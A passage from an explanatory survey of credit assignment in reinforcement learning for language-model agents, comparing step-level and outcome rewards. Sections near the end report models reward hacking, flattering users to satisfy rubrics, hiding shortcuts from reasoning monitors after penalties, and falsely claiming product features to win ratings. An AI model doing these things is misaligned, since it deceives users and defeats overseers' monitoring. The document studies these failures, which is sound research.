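VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on both sets of problems. The extra completions made each round of training take up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. But the models improved more in each round, so the larger one passed PPO's best result in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about a third.

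The same method takes far more computation for agents. If an agent takes 64 turns and VinePPO restarts it nine times before each turn, the restarts add up to 18,720 turns, about 290 times the length of the original attempt. Each restart also requires restoring the agent's surroundings. In mathematics, feeding the model its earlier text is nearly enough, but an agent may have changed files or sent messages, and restoring its text does not undo those actions.

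### Comparing attempts that meet in the same state

Agents sometimes reach the same situation in several attempts without any restarting. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) presents a method, GiGPO, that finds these meeting points afterwards and compares what the agent did there. It adds the comparison to the usual GRPO advantage, with a fixed weight ω:

A = A(attempt) + ω · A(step)

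Suppose that in each of the eight attempts above, the agent was trying to buy a particular shirt from an online shop. In four attempts, it reached the same page of search results. It clicked on the right shirt in three of these and went on to succeed in two, but in the third it later chose the wrong size. In the fourth, it clicked on the wrong shirt and failed.

The four results are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. GiGPO therefore gives each click a step advantage of +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. With ω = 1, and ignoring discounting, the right click gets an average of +1.29 over its three attempts and the wrong click gets −1.58. Under GRPO alone, the averages would be +0.96 and −0.58, so GiGPO separates the two choices more.

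GiGPO still penalizes the correct click in the attempt that later failed, because it scores the click by the result of that attempt. The click gets −1.58, compared with −0.58 under GRPO.

GiGPO needs no extra attempts, but it depends on finding identical states. If no state recurs, the step term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. It works well on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where agents often see the same room or page again.

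Results on open-ended research are mixed. Yin, Yin and colleagues (*Self-Credit*, 2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching the web and tested it on the GAIA question set. It scored 23.4 percent before training, 34.3 percent after GRPO and 13.3 percent after GiGPO. Misleading matches may explain GiGPO's low score, because two attempts can show the same page after very different histories. A lack of repeated states can't explain it, since GiGPO would then have matched GRPO.

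### Looking back from a known success

Another approach starts from the result. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compared the probability that an agent took an action, given what followed, with the probability that its policy gave the action beforehand:

ρ = h(a | s, success) ÷ π(a | s)

Here h is the hindsight probability. If ρ is above 1, the action made success more likely. If ρ equals 1, the action was irrelevant, and if ρ is below 1, the action made success less likely.

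In the shirt example, three of the four agents at the results page clicked the right shirt, so π is 0.75. Both agents that succeeded had clicked it, so h is 1, and ρ = 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33. For the wrong shirt, ρ is 0.

Bayes' rule gives a second way to calculate the same ratio, as the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. Two of the three agents who clicked on the right shirt succeeded, compared with two of all four at the page, and ⅔ ÷ ½ is also 1.33. The advantage follows directly:

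A(s, a) = (ρ − 1) · v(s) = 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.17

The ratio is useful when a program can learn h more easily than values. The program can then learn from one result about every action available to it, including those it did not take. Rewards that an action did not influence add nothing to its credit, since ρ − 1 is zero for them.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea only on small artificial tasks. In one task, the first choice decided whether the final reward was good or bad, and the steps in between gave random rewards. The version that assigned credit in hindsight from later states was the least affected by this noise. A version that used the total return instead did no better than the ordinary method, because it had to learn the noise too. They left open whether the approach would work with large networks.

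### Two ways to estimate the hindsight ratio

The original way of learning h is hard to apply to language models, because their actions are pieces of text with too many alternatives to list. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a separate network for h. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This step takes 8.3 percent of training time, because the model only has to score existing text.

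HCAPO divides this probability by the average for all actions in the same attempt, limits the ratio to a fixed range, and uses it to adjust the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, HCAPO cancels any negative adjustment so that a poor estimate does less harm.

The average is a questionable substitute for π. Suppose the model gives a routine click a probability of 0.9 whether or not it is given the outcome. The true ratio is 1, so the click deserves no credit. But if the average for the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO calculates 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. In the same attempt, a pivotal search whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the model is given the outcome has a true ratio of 4, but HCAPO calculates 0.67. The method may therefore reward actions for being predictable.

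With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO beat GRPO by 13.8 percentage points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop. Its agents also took about 5.8 steps per WebShop attempt instead of 7.8. Its lead over GiGPO was only 0.6 and 1.0 points on the same benchmarks, well within the variation between training runs.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the second form of the ratio, which requires only the chance of success before and after an action. It merges all the attempts in a group into one map, with identical states combined into a single point. It gives successful endings a value of 1 and failed endings 0, then works backwards, setting each state's value to 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it. Without that discount, a detour that ended in success would not be penalized. The credit for a step is the change in the logarithm of the value, which is the logarithm of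 ρ.

GraphHCA then standardises this credit among all the steps taken from the same state. In the shirt example, all three correct clicks lead to the same product page, so each gets +0.58, and the wrong click gets −1.73. In the attempt where the agent later chose the wrong size, the correct click has a GRPO advantage of −0.58. These two values cancel, so training no longer penalises the correct click for the later mistake.

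With the 7-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA succeeded on 96.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.4 percent for GRPO. Its extra calculations took 0.062 percent of the running time. Zhu and colleagues also tried valuing each state by its best observed continuation instead of the average, although one lucky continuation is weak evidence of what the agent will usually do. With a smaller model, this change reduced success on ALFWorld from 95.7 to 90.1 percent.

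The calculation is exact only if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and if the chance of success doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state. Simulated houses and shops come close to meeting these conditions, but a live website doesn't, because its stock and prices change between attempts.

### How much weight should a single step get?

Credit for a whole attempt is crude, but it uses a result that every attempt has. Credit for a step is more specific, but it may rest on a comparison of two or three attempts. GiGPO mixes the two in the same proportion everywhere. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which varies the mixture from step to step:

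A = (1 − λ) · A(attempt) + λ · A(step)

λ = min( 0.5 + 0.25 · c, 1 )

Here c measures how surprising a response was. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for the whole attempt. A typical response has c = 1 and gets a step weight of 0.75, while one that is twice as surprising gets a weight of 1. Surprising responses get more weight because an unlikely response suggests a real choice between different actions, where credit for the step is useful enough to justify its extra noise. But c is misleading when only the wording of a response is surprising.

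GACA's designers compared several mixtures on ALFWorld, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Mixture | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Credit for the whole attempt only | 85.9% |
| Credit for the step only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture (λ = 0.5) | 93.1% |
| Fixed mixture close to GACA's average (λ = 0.75) | 92.4% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

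Combining the two kinds of credit seems to help, since all three fixed mixtures tested beat either kind alone. It is less certain that adapting the mixture helps further. The adaptive mixture's lead over the best fixed one is about five tasks out of 128, each model was trained only once, and the reported results come from the checkpoint that scored highest during that run. Shuffling the weights also gave a score 3.9 points lower than a fixed mixture with nearly the same average. Either uneven weights do harm when they fall on the wrong steps, or scores vary that much between training runs.

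### Using the model's own account of what mattered

Some agents have to summarise their work as they go because the full history does not fit in the model's input. In Self-Credit, a method from Yin and colleagues at Meta, the model cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence whenever it writes a summary. Training then gives extra credit to the cited turns if the attempt succeeds.

A model could exploit this by citing everything. Self-Credit therefore compares the citations with those from other attempts at the same question, treating two searches as equivalent if they found largely the same documents. Equivalent turns get a larger boost if they are cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, but no boost if they are cited in both successful and failed attempts. If they are cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones, their penalty increases.

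Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require repeated searches of a fixed collection of documents. The larger of their two models had 32 billion parameters and used about 39 turns per question.

| Method on BrowseComp-Plus | 8-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Summaries with equal credit for every turn | 32.1% | 36.9% |
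| Citations without the check against other attempts | 28.9% | 41.0% |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 47.0% |

Part of the gain over GRPO comes from the summaries, so the second row is a fairer comparison. The gain over that row is 8.5 points for the smaller model and 10.1 for the larger. Unchecked citations seem to have helped the larger model but not the smaller one, so a model's judgments of its own steps may be useful only if the model is fairly capable or something else corrects them. The test had 83 questions, each worth 1.2 points, so differences of a few points mean little.

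GRPO, GiGPO, HCAPO, GraphHCA and Self-Credit all start from differences in results, so they don't help when every attempt in a group fails. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to the attempt's score, a negative one subtracts 0.1, and a neutral one adds nothing. Two failed attempts can then have different scores. But every token in an attempt still shares one advantage, so the assessments help to rank attempts without assigning credit to single steps.

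An agent could score higher by collecting positive assessments than by completing the task, since thirty positive assessments are worth 3 points and completion is worth 1. Wang and colleagues limit this risk by leaving the assessments out of the score for the first 40 training steps, phasing them in by step 50, and phasing them out again between steps 70 and 80.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose from 86.7 percent under GRPO to 96.9 percent. Nearly half of that gain, and almost nine-tenths of the gain on WebShop, appeared when the agent wrote assessments but got no reward for them. Much of the benefit therefore came from having the agent assess its situation before acting.

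### What would settle whether a step helped?

All these methods estimate credit, but few measure what an action caused. Zhang gives two results that show what measuring this requires.

A researcher can save the complete state just before an action, run the action from there, and then restore the state and run an alternative. If the same policy, scoring rule and sources of chance apply afterwards, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect compared with that alternative. One could compare two candidate moves in Go this way, by playing out the same position many times with each move.

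The complete state includes files, running programs, databases and anything else that can affect the result. Even when a model works alone, feeding its earlier text back to it may not reproduce its internal state exactly. Zhang therefore recommends repeating identical branches to see how much their results differ by chance.

The second result, mentioned earlier, concerns records that leave out a hidden condition. Suppose a telephone agent offers a refund to exactly the half of its customers who sound angry, and every call ends well. The transcripts do not record tone of voice, so they are fully consistent with two possibilities. Perhaps the angry customers would have left without a refund, and the calm ones would have stayed either way. Offering a refund to a random customer would then raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Or perhaps the angry customers would have stayed without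 a refund, but an unexpected refund would have made the calm ones suspicious and driven them away. Offering a refund to a random customer would then lower the chance of success by 50 points.

Records can identify an action's effect if nothing hidden influences both the choice of action and the result, and if the agent sometimes takes each action in the same situation. GiGPO and GraphHCA come close to meeting these conditions in simple simulations, where the visible state contains most of what matters. HCAPO's probabilities and Self-Credit's citations are predictions about which steps mattered. These predictions can improve training even if they are wrong about causes, so higher scores do not show that they are correct. Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full, only 10 explicitly dealt with hidden information.

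### How far does the evidence reach?

Three of the studies report results for the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and WebShop, which makes their figures look comparable:

| Study | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 73.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
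| GraphHCA | WebShop | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| GACA | WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% | 83.6% |

Results from different studies of these methods are not directly comparable. The figures for plain GRPO on WebShop differ by 9.3 points between studies, which is more than HCAPO's gain over GRPO. Zhu and colleagues' GRPO agent outperforms Tan and colleagues' HCAPO agent. The HCAPO and GACA studies took their GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers, so differences in software and settings may account for some of the apparent progress. The amount of training also differed. GraphHCA's smaller model reached 95.7 percent on ALFWorld after 150 updates, while GACA's smaller model was at 92.2 percent by then and reached its reported 96.9 percent at update 275.

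The most consistent finding is that giving some form of credit for single steps beats GRPO in these two simulations, by 13 to 24 points on ALFWorld. It remains unclear which form is best, and more tests on ALFWorld would help little because several methods now complete more than 95 percent of its tasks.

These tasks are also short. In the GACA study, agents had at most 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. Self-Credit's larger model used 39 turns per question, which is closer to real work but still fewer than the 64 turns of the software task described earlier. On a project lasting days, an agent would rarely see the same state twice, restarting would take a long time, and some actions could not be undone. GiGPO, GraphHCA and VinePPO rely on tasks without these problems.

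Large companies have published parts of their methods. According to Zhang, PPO helped train ChatGPT and Claude, and DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Researchers at Tencent worked on HCAPO, at JD.com on GACA, and at Meta on Self-Credit. Their experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how any laboratory trains its strongest agents.

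## Is it better to reward the steps or the result?

GRPO and its refinements start from a result and estimate how much each step contributed. Alternatively, people, or models trained on their judgements, can score the steps directly. This takes far more labour than checking a final answer, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth the effort.

### The case for judging only results

Leike and colleagues argue that people should judge how a task turned out and leave the learning algorithm to solve the credit assignment problem, which is to find which actions mattered. In Go, a person can tell who won a finished game by counting the score, but needs years of study to explain which moves won it.

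People who score individual actions need to know what good play looks like. Leike and colleagues note that an agent trained this way typically doesn't become much better than people. If professionals had scored AlphaGo's moves during training, they would probably have marked down shoulder hits on the fifth line, such as move 37, and the program might never have played it.

The argument rests on the assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many of the tasks people care about, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". "Easier" can mean taking less labour or fewer insights. The assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. To check whether "no" is the right answer to "Is 91 a prime number?", an evaluator has to work out the answer. If the evaluator also asks for an explanation, the assumption holds, since "91 is 7 times 13" is easier to check than to find.

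Results are also hard to judge when they come late or are difficult to measure, as with the gene released into an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues propose that trained agents help people evaluate the results, an idea called recursive reward modelling. Even a result that is easy to check may come from bad work.

### Two experiments with mathematics problems

A language model can multiply 2 by 2 when it should add them and still get 4. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind measured how often models reach right answers through wrong reasoning. They trained some models using only whether the final answer to a school-level problem was right, and others using human-written solutions or people's judgements of each step.

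Outcome feedback led to about as many correct answers as process feedback and needed far fewer labels. But getting the steps right as well required process feedback or a reward model that imitated it. The best results cut wrong final answers from the previous record of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

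A reward model can learn to approximate process feedback without being trained on step labels. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model learns to predict whether each step is right. Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome reward model's scores for unfinished solutions agreed with people's step labels more often than with the outcome labels it had trained on. Recognising a correct step was probably easier for the network than working out the answer.

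Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a similar comparison at OpenAI, with competition problems and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The process reward model trained on these labels scored a solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers submitted the one with the highest score. The submitted solution was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems when the process reward model did the scoring and for 72.4 percent when an outcome reward model did. The most common answer was correct for 69.6 percent.

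The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, fairer comparison. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and compared three ways of labelling the same solutions: judging each step, judging the whole solution, and checking only the final answer. They varied the training data from 1 to 200 solutions per problem and had each trained model pick the best of 500 solutions. Judging each step gave the best results at every amount of data. Judging whole solutions with the large model also worked noticeably better than checking final answers, probably because a final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

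The earlier study found that process feedback gave no advantage in final answers, while the later one found a clear advantage. The later study's harder problems and larger number of labels may explain the difference. But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Training a model against a reward model gives it many more chances to learn outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

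### Step labels without human labellers

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, and people would have to do it again for each new kind of task. *Math-Shepherd* (2024), by Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and others, showed how to compute step labels from results. As in VinePPO, a model completes the solution several times from each step. If three of eight completions reach the known answer, the label is 0.375 under a "soft" rule, or 1 under a "hard" rule, which gives 1 if any completion succeeds. A process reward model then learns to predict the labels, so later training can score steps without further completions.

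Training with these step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school-level problems from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8 percent. On competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.6 percent to 33.0 percent with step rewards and 31.3 percent with the outcome reward model. On both sets, the outcome reward model therefore produced more than 60 percent of the improvement that step rewards did.

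Math-Shepherd scores steps using only information from final answers. It therefore gives a wrong step a good label if the model usually recovers from it, and a right step a bad label if the model can't finish the solution from there. Researchers who want step rewards to keep agents from pursuing strategies that people cannot check need step rewards that do not depend on outcomes.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, found a flaw in rewarding an agent after each step according to its chance of success. The agent can collect the most reward by staying in promising situations, even when another route ends better. Suppose an agent has three steps to repair a program. A patch works 80 percent of the time, whatever the agent does next. A rewrite works every time if the last step is done right, but the agent's current policy gets that step right only 20 percent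 of the time. The policy chooses each route half the time, so its chance of success at the start is 50 percent.

| Route | Chance of success after each step | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| Rewrite, with the last step right | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.5 |

Rewarding the agent at each step for its chance of success favours the patch, although the rewrite is better. Rewarding it for the change in that chance favours the rewrite, because the changes add up to the final chance of success minus the starting one. Jia and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that maximises the advantages of any fixed policy, used as step rewards, also maximises the original reward. If the step rewards are action values instead, the agent's policy can fall short of the best one by a third of the largest possible reward.

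In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) had already recommended rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success. They measured that chance with a separate policy, which they called a prover, because if the agent's own policy completes the task, the step scores add little to what the results already teach it. A prover that always succeeds or always fails is useless, because no step changes its chances. A prover weaker than the agent can still help. In their experiments, training with step rewards from a suitable prover needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as training with an outcome reward model, and raised accuracy by more than 6 percent.

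### Why DeepSeek went back to results

In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO worked better with step scores than with a score for the whole solution. Less than a year later, DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without step scores. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts.

DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. Labels made by a model were not good enough, and people could not produce labels on the necessary scale. DeepSeek also objected that a learned judge leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the judge to keep up takes computation and complicates the work. It still considered process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

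DeepSeek gave no figures for its failed attempts, but the success of training on results is well documented. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition with rewards only for the final answer and its format. It helped that the model could already solve some problems. If each attempt has a 15.6 percent chance of success, a group of 16 contains at least one success about 93 percent of the time.

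### How much data does a missing step score cost?

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, scoring every step has only a limited benefit, although common sense suggests it should make learning much faster. They assume that each step has a hidden reward, that the evaluator sees only the total, and that the learner works from a fixed set of recorded episodes.

The learner first looks for step rewards that would explain the totals. A shopper could work out the price of each item in the same way from receipts that show only the total, given enough different baskets. Formally, it chooses the reward function r̂ that minimises

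Σ ( r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R )²

where R is the recorded total for an episode of H steps, and the outer sum runs over all episodes. The learner can then apply any method designed for step rewards. If the total never exceeds 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, leaving out constants, at most

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) ÷ n )

Here n is the number of episodes, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the records cover what the new policy will do. It is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a situation to how often the records show that action there.

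Coverage is the condition that matters most. If every receipt with bread also includes milk, nobody can work out the price of bread alone, so the receipts can't be used to predict the bill of a shopper who starts buying only bread. But Jia and colleagues showed that the records need to cover only individual actions in the situations where they are taken, not whole episodes. Suppose the records come from an agent that chose at random between two options at each of 100 steps, and that earlier choices did not affect later situations. A new policy that always takes the first option has C = 2, since each of its actions appears in half the episodes, even though its exact sequence of 100 choices would appear only once in about 10^30 episodes.

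Step scores can still save a lot of data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that learning only from total scores requires an extra factor of H in data in the worst case, where H is the number of steps, and that no algorithm can avoid this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) studies a related problem, learning to verify chains of reasoning in which every step is necessary. For this problem, learning from whole-chain labels takes about H ÷ ln H times as many examples as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

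Learning from the result alone can take an enormous number of attempts when the result is not a sum of rewards for each step. Ren and Xie considered tasks that succeed only if every step is right, and proved that a learner may need about 2^H episodes for a task with H steps. A lock that opens only when all 20 of its switches are set correctly has about a million settings, and each failure rules out just one. If a light showed whether each switch was right, one attempt would be enough to find the correct setting. Many tasks for agents resemble this lock, since one fatal error ruins the attempt. Trained language models avoid the worst case because they already tend to get most of the steps right.

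The results are also mixed for agents that collect their own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm that learns from total rewards alone, in a number of attempts that grows roughly as H³. They also built a two-step task in which learning from totals takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, the number grows only as d². They warn against fitting the step rewards first and exploring afterwards, because a wrong early estimate can keep the agent from ever visiting the situations that would correct it.

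Jia and colleagues conclude that if process feedback works better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in the algorithms that learn from outcomes. That conclusion is too strong for language models. When each token is an action, the situation includes all the text so far, and they acknowledge that covering single actions then amounts to covering whole episodes. The theorem supports their conclusion better for a robot or a board game, where many histories lead to the same situation.

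### Step rewards for agents

Math-Shepherd's way of labelling steps is impractical for most agents because restarting a 64-turn task from every turn multiplies the work by hundreds. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that the labels are unreliable even on the short, simple tasks where researchers have used them. Recent methods therefore get step scores from a model that judges each step or from signals inside the agent.

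*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a judge model score each turn after seeing what happened immediately afterwards, such as the output of a command. It asks for m scores and adds their average to the outcome o:

reward for a step = o + ( r₁ + … + r_m ) ÷ m

Suppose each step's reward is the sum of the result, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and a judge's score, +1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. A good step in a failed attempt then gets 1 and a bad step in a successful attempt gets 0. The judge's score can therefore outweigh the result, which is desirable only if the judge is right. *OpenClaw-RL* cites an earlier system, RLAnything, in which combining the two rewards consistently beat using outcome rewards alone on text games, coding and operating graphical programs.

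Step scores can also come from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its text. *AttnSR* (2026) traces attention backwards from the agent's final response to find the steps it relied on. It rewards those steps if the last step did better than a running average and penalizes them otherwise. The method needs no judge and no extra attempts. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, agents trained with it did better at every point in training, with 29.9 percent fewer interactions. The benefit depended on which steps received the rewards, since accumulating step rewards alone did not produce it. However, the steps the model relied on may not be the ones that made it succeed.

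Step rewards of this kind can also change what the agent is trying to do. A standard result from 1999, by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, identifies a form of step reward that never does. Give every situation a score Φ and add this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, an agent that moves to a better situation and back again gains nothing, because the two changes cancel. The self-assessments that Wang and colleagues reward do not have this form, so the researchers phase out the reward before training ends.

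So far in these experiments, combining step scores with outcomes has usually worked better than using outcomes alone. The evidence that the step scores are correct is much weaker. Zhang found that 32 of the 42 methods he examined in full deal explicitly with steps whose correctness nobody can check directly.

### Tasks that no program can check

Many results are as hard to check as the steps. No program can decide whether a medical answer or a research report is good, so developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model grade each one. If c_j is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight, the reward is:

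reward = Σ w_j·c_j ÷ Σ w_j

Suppose a question about chest pain has a rubric with 10 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began and 5 for warning against driving. An answer that omits only the warning scores 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) compared this method with asking a judge model for a single overall grade. Rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by up to about 30 percent in relative terms. This is good evidence that separate questions produce a more useful reward than an overall grade. But HealthBench itself grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so part of the gain may come from training the model to satisfy rubrics. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues warn more generally that if developers train and test agents with the same assumptions about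 what counts as progress, the tests cannot reveal that the assumptions are wrong.

Like KataGo's ownership targets, a rubric breaks the result into parts, so it provides more than one bit per attempt. But unlike KataGo, a model trained on rubrics is rewarded for each part, so the measurement problem returns. Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that their model learned to open its answers by flattering the user and end them by praising its own work, so they had to add criteria that penalised both habits.

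Fixed criteria also stop being useful once the agent meets them all. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains an agent to write research reports from web searches. A language model compares the agent's current attempts and writes new criteria that distinguish the better ones. This helps the criteria stay useful as the agent improves, but the quality of the reward still depends on the model that writes and applies them.

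DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning when it moved from problems with numerical answers to proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. A proof is an unusually favourable case because its steps are the result, so a judge needs only what is on the page. A report on a company's prospects, by contrast, may meet every criterion and still turn out to be wrong a year later.

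### When training penalises visible reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is the easiest kind of step to inspect, but scoring it can make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

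*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 percent refers to the frequency of words associated with reward hacking. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts increased by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was disappearing.

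This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the figures depend on how well Google could detect shortcuts. But in a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the difference. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

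## Should the evaluator see what happened afterwards?

An evaluator who scores an answer as soon as it appears has to guess how useful it will be, and the system that wrote the answer can influence that guess. Waiting for the consequences removes the need to guess, but consequences also depend on luck, so an evaluator who sees them may blame a good decision for a bad result.

### Why instant ratings reward advice that sounds good

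Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The ratings usually come at the end of a conversation, before anyone has acted on the chatbot's advice.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. If the assistant says so, the customer leaves disappointed and gives it three stars out of five. If it claims that one of the televisions has 8K, the customer buys that television and gives five stars. Training on these ratings makes the false claim more likely. The customer would give one star after unpacking the television, but by then the training program has recorded five.

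Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two estimates of the benefit U that the customer will eventually get:

foresight value = E[ U | what the customer believes after the conversation ]

hindsight value = E[ U | what a separate simulator predicts about the world ]

An instant rating reflects the foresight value. The assistant can increase that value by helping the customer choose better or, often more easily, by raising the customer's hopes.

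### Showing the evaluator a simulated future

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and some people would buy the wrong television before the assistant learned anything. Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate the consequences instead. A real or simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. The simulator then produces an outcome, such as the television arriving with only 4K resolution. The evaluator rates the conversation after seeing this outcome, and training continues as usual.

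The simulation doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose it gets the resolution wrong for one purchase in five, whatever the assistant said. The false claim then earns five stars a fifth of the time and one star otherwise, an average of 1.8. The honest answer still earns three, because no purchase follows it. The false claim would earn more on average only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time. This assumes the assistant can't influence the errors, which developers can arrange by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input.

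That precaution stops the assistant from misleading the simulator, but the assistant still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator consistently overrates one brand, training will favour recommending that brand, much as KataGo's adversary learned to steer games towards rings.

The simulation must also run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues proved that stopping it after N steps changes the estimated difference between two assistants by at most

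γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) ÷ (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for a step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a 50-step simulation leaves out at most 0.5 percent of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.99, it may leave out 60 percent. The guarantee therefore covers distant consequences only if discounting has already made them unimportant.

### Three kinds of advice and a study with people

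Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about which product to buy, which restaurant to choose and which online course to take. The assistant could see a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer needed a particular feature but could not see the table. True utility was −1 if the customer chose an option without that feature, 0 if the customer chose nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest option with that feature divided by the price the customer paid.

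In training, a large language model replaced the human evaluator and also ran the simulation. The shopping results below are for an assistant with 7 billion parameters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an alternative to PPO that learns from pairs of answers without a reward model. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the evaluator saw | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
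| PPO | Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Conversation only | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Outcome simulated by the large model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and instant ratings, the assistant earned almost perfect satisfaction scores. Yet at least 71 percent of its customers must have bought something unsuitable, because only unsuitable purchases score below zero. An assistant that persuaded everyone to buy nothing would have done better. Replacing the large simulator with a much weaker one lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, which supports the argument that moderate errors do little harm.

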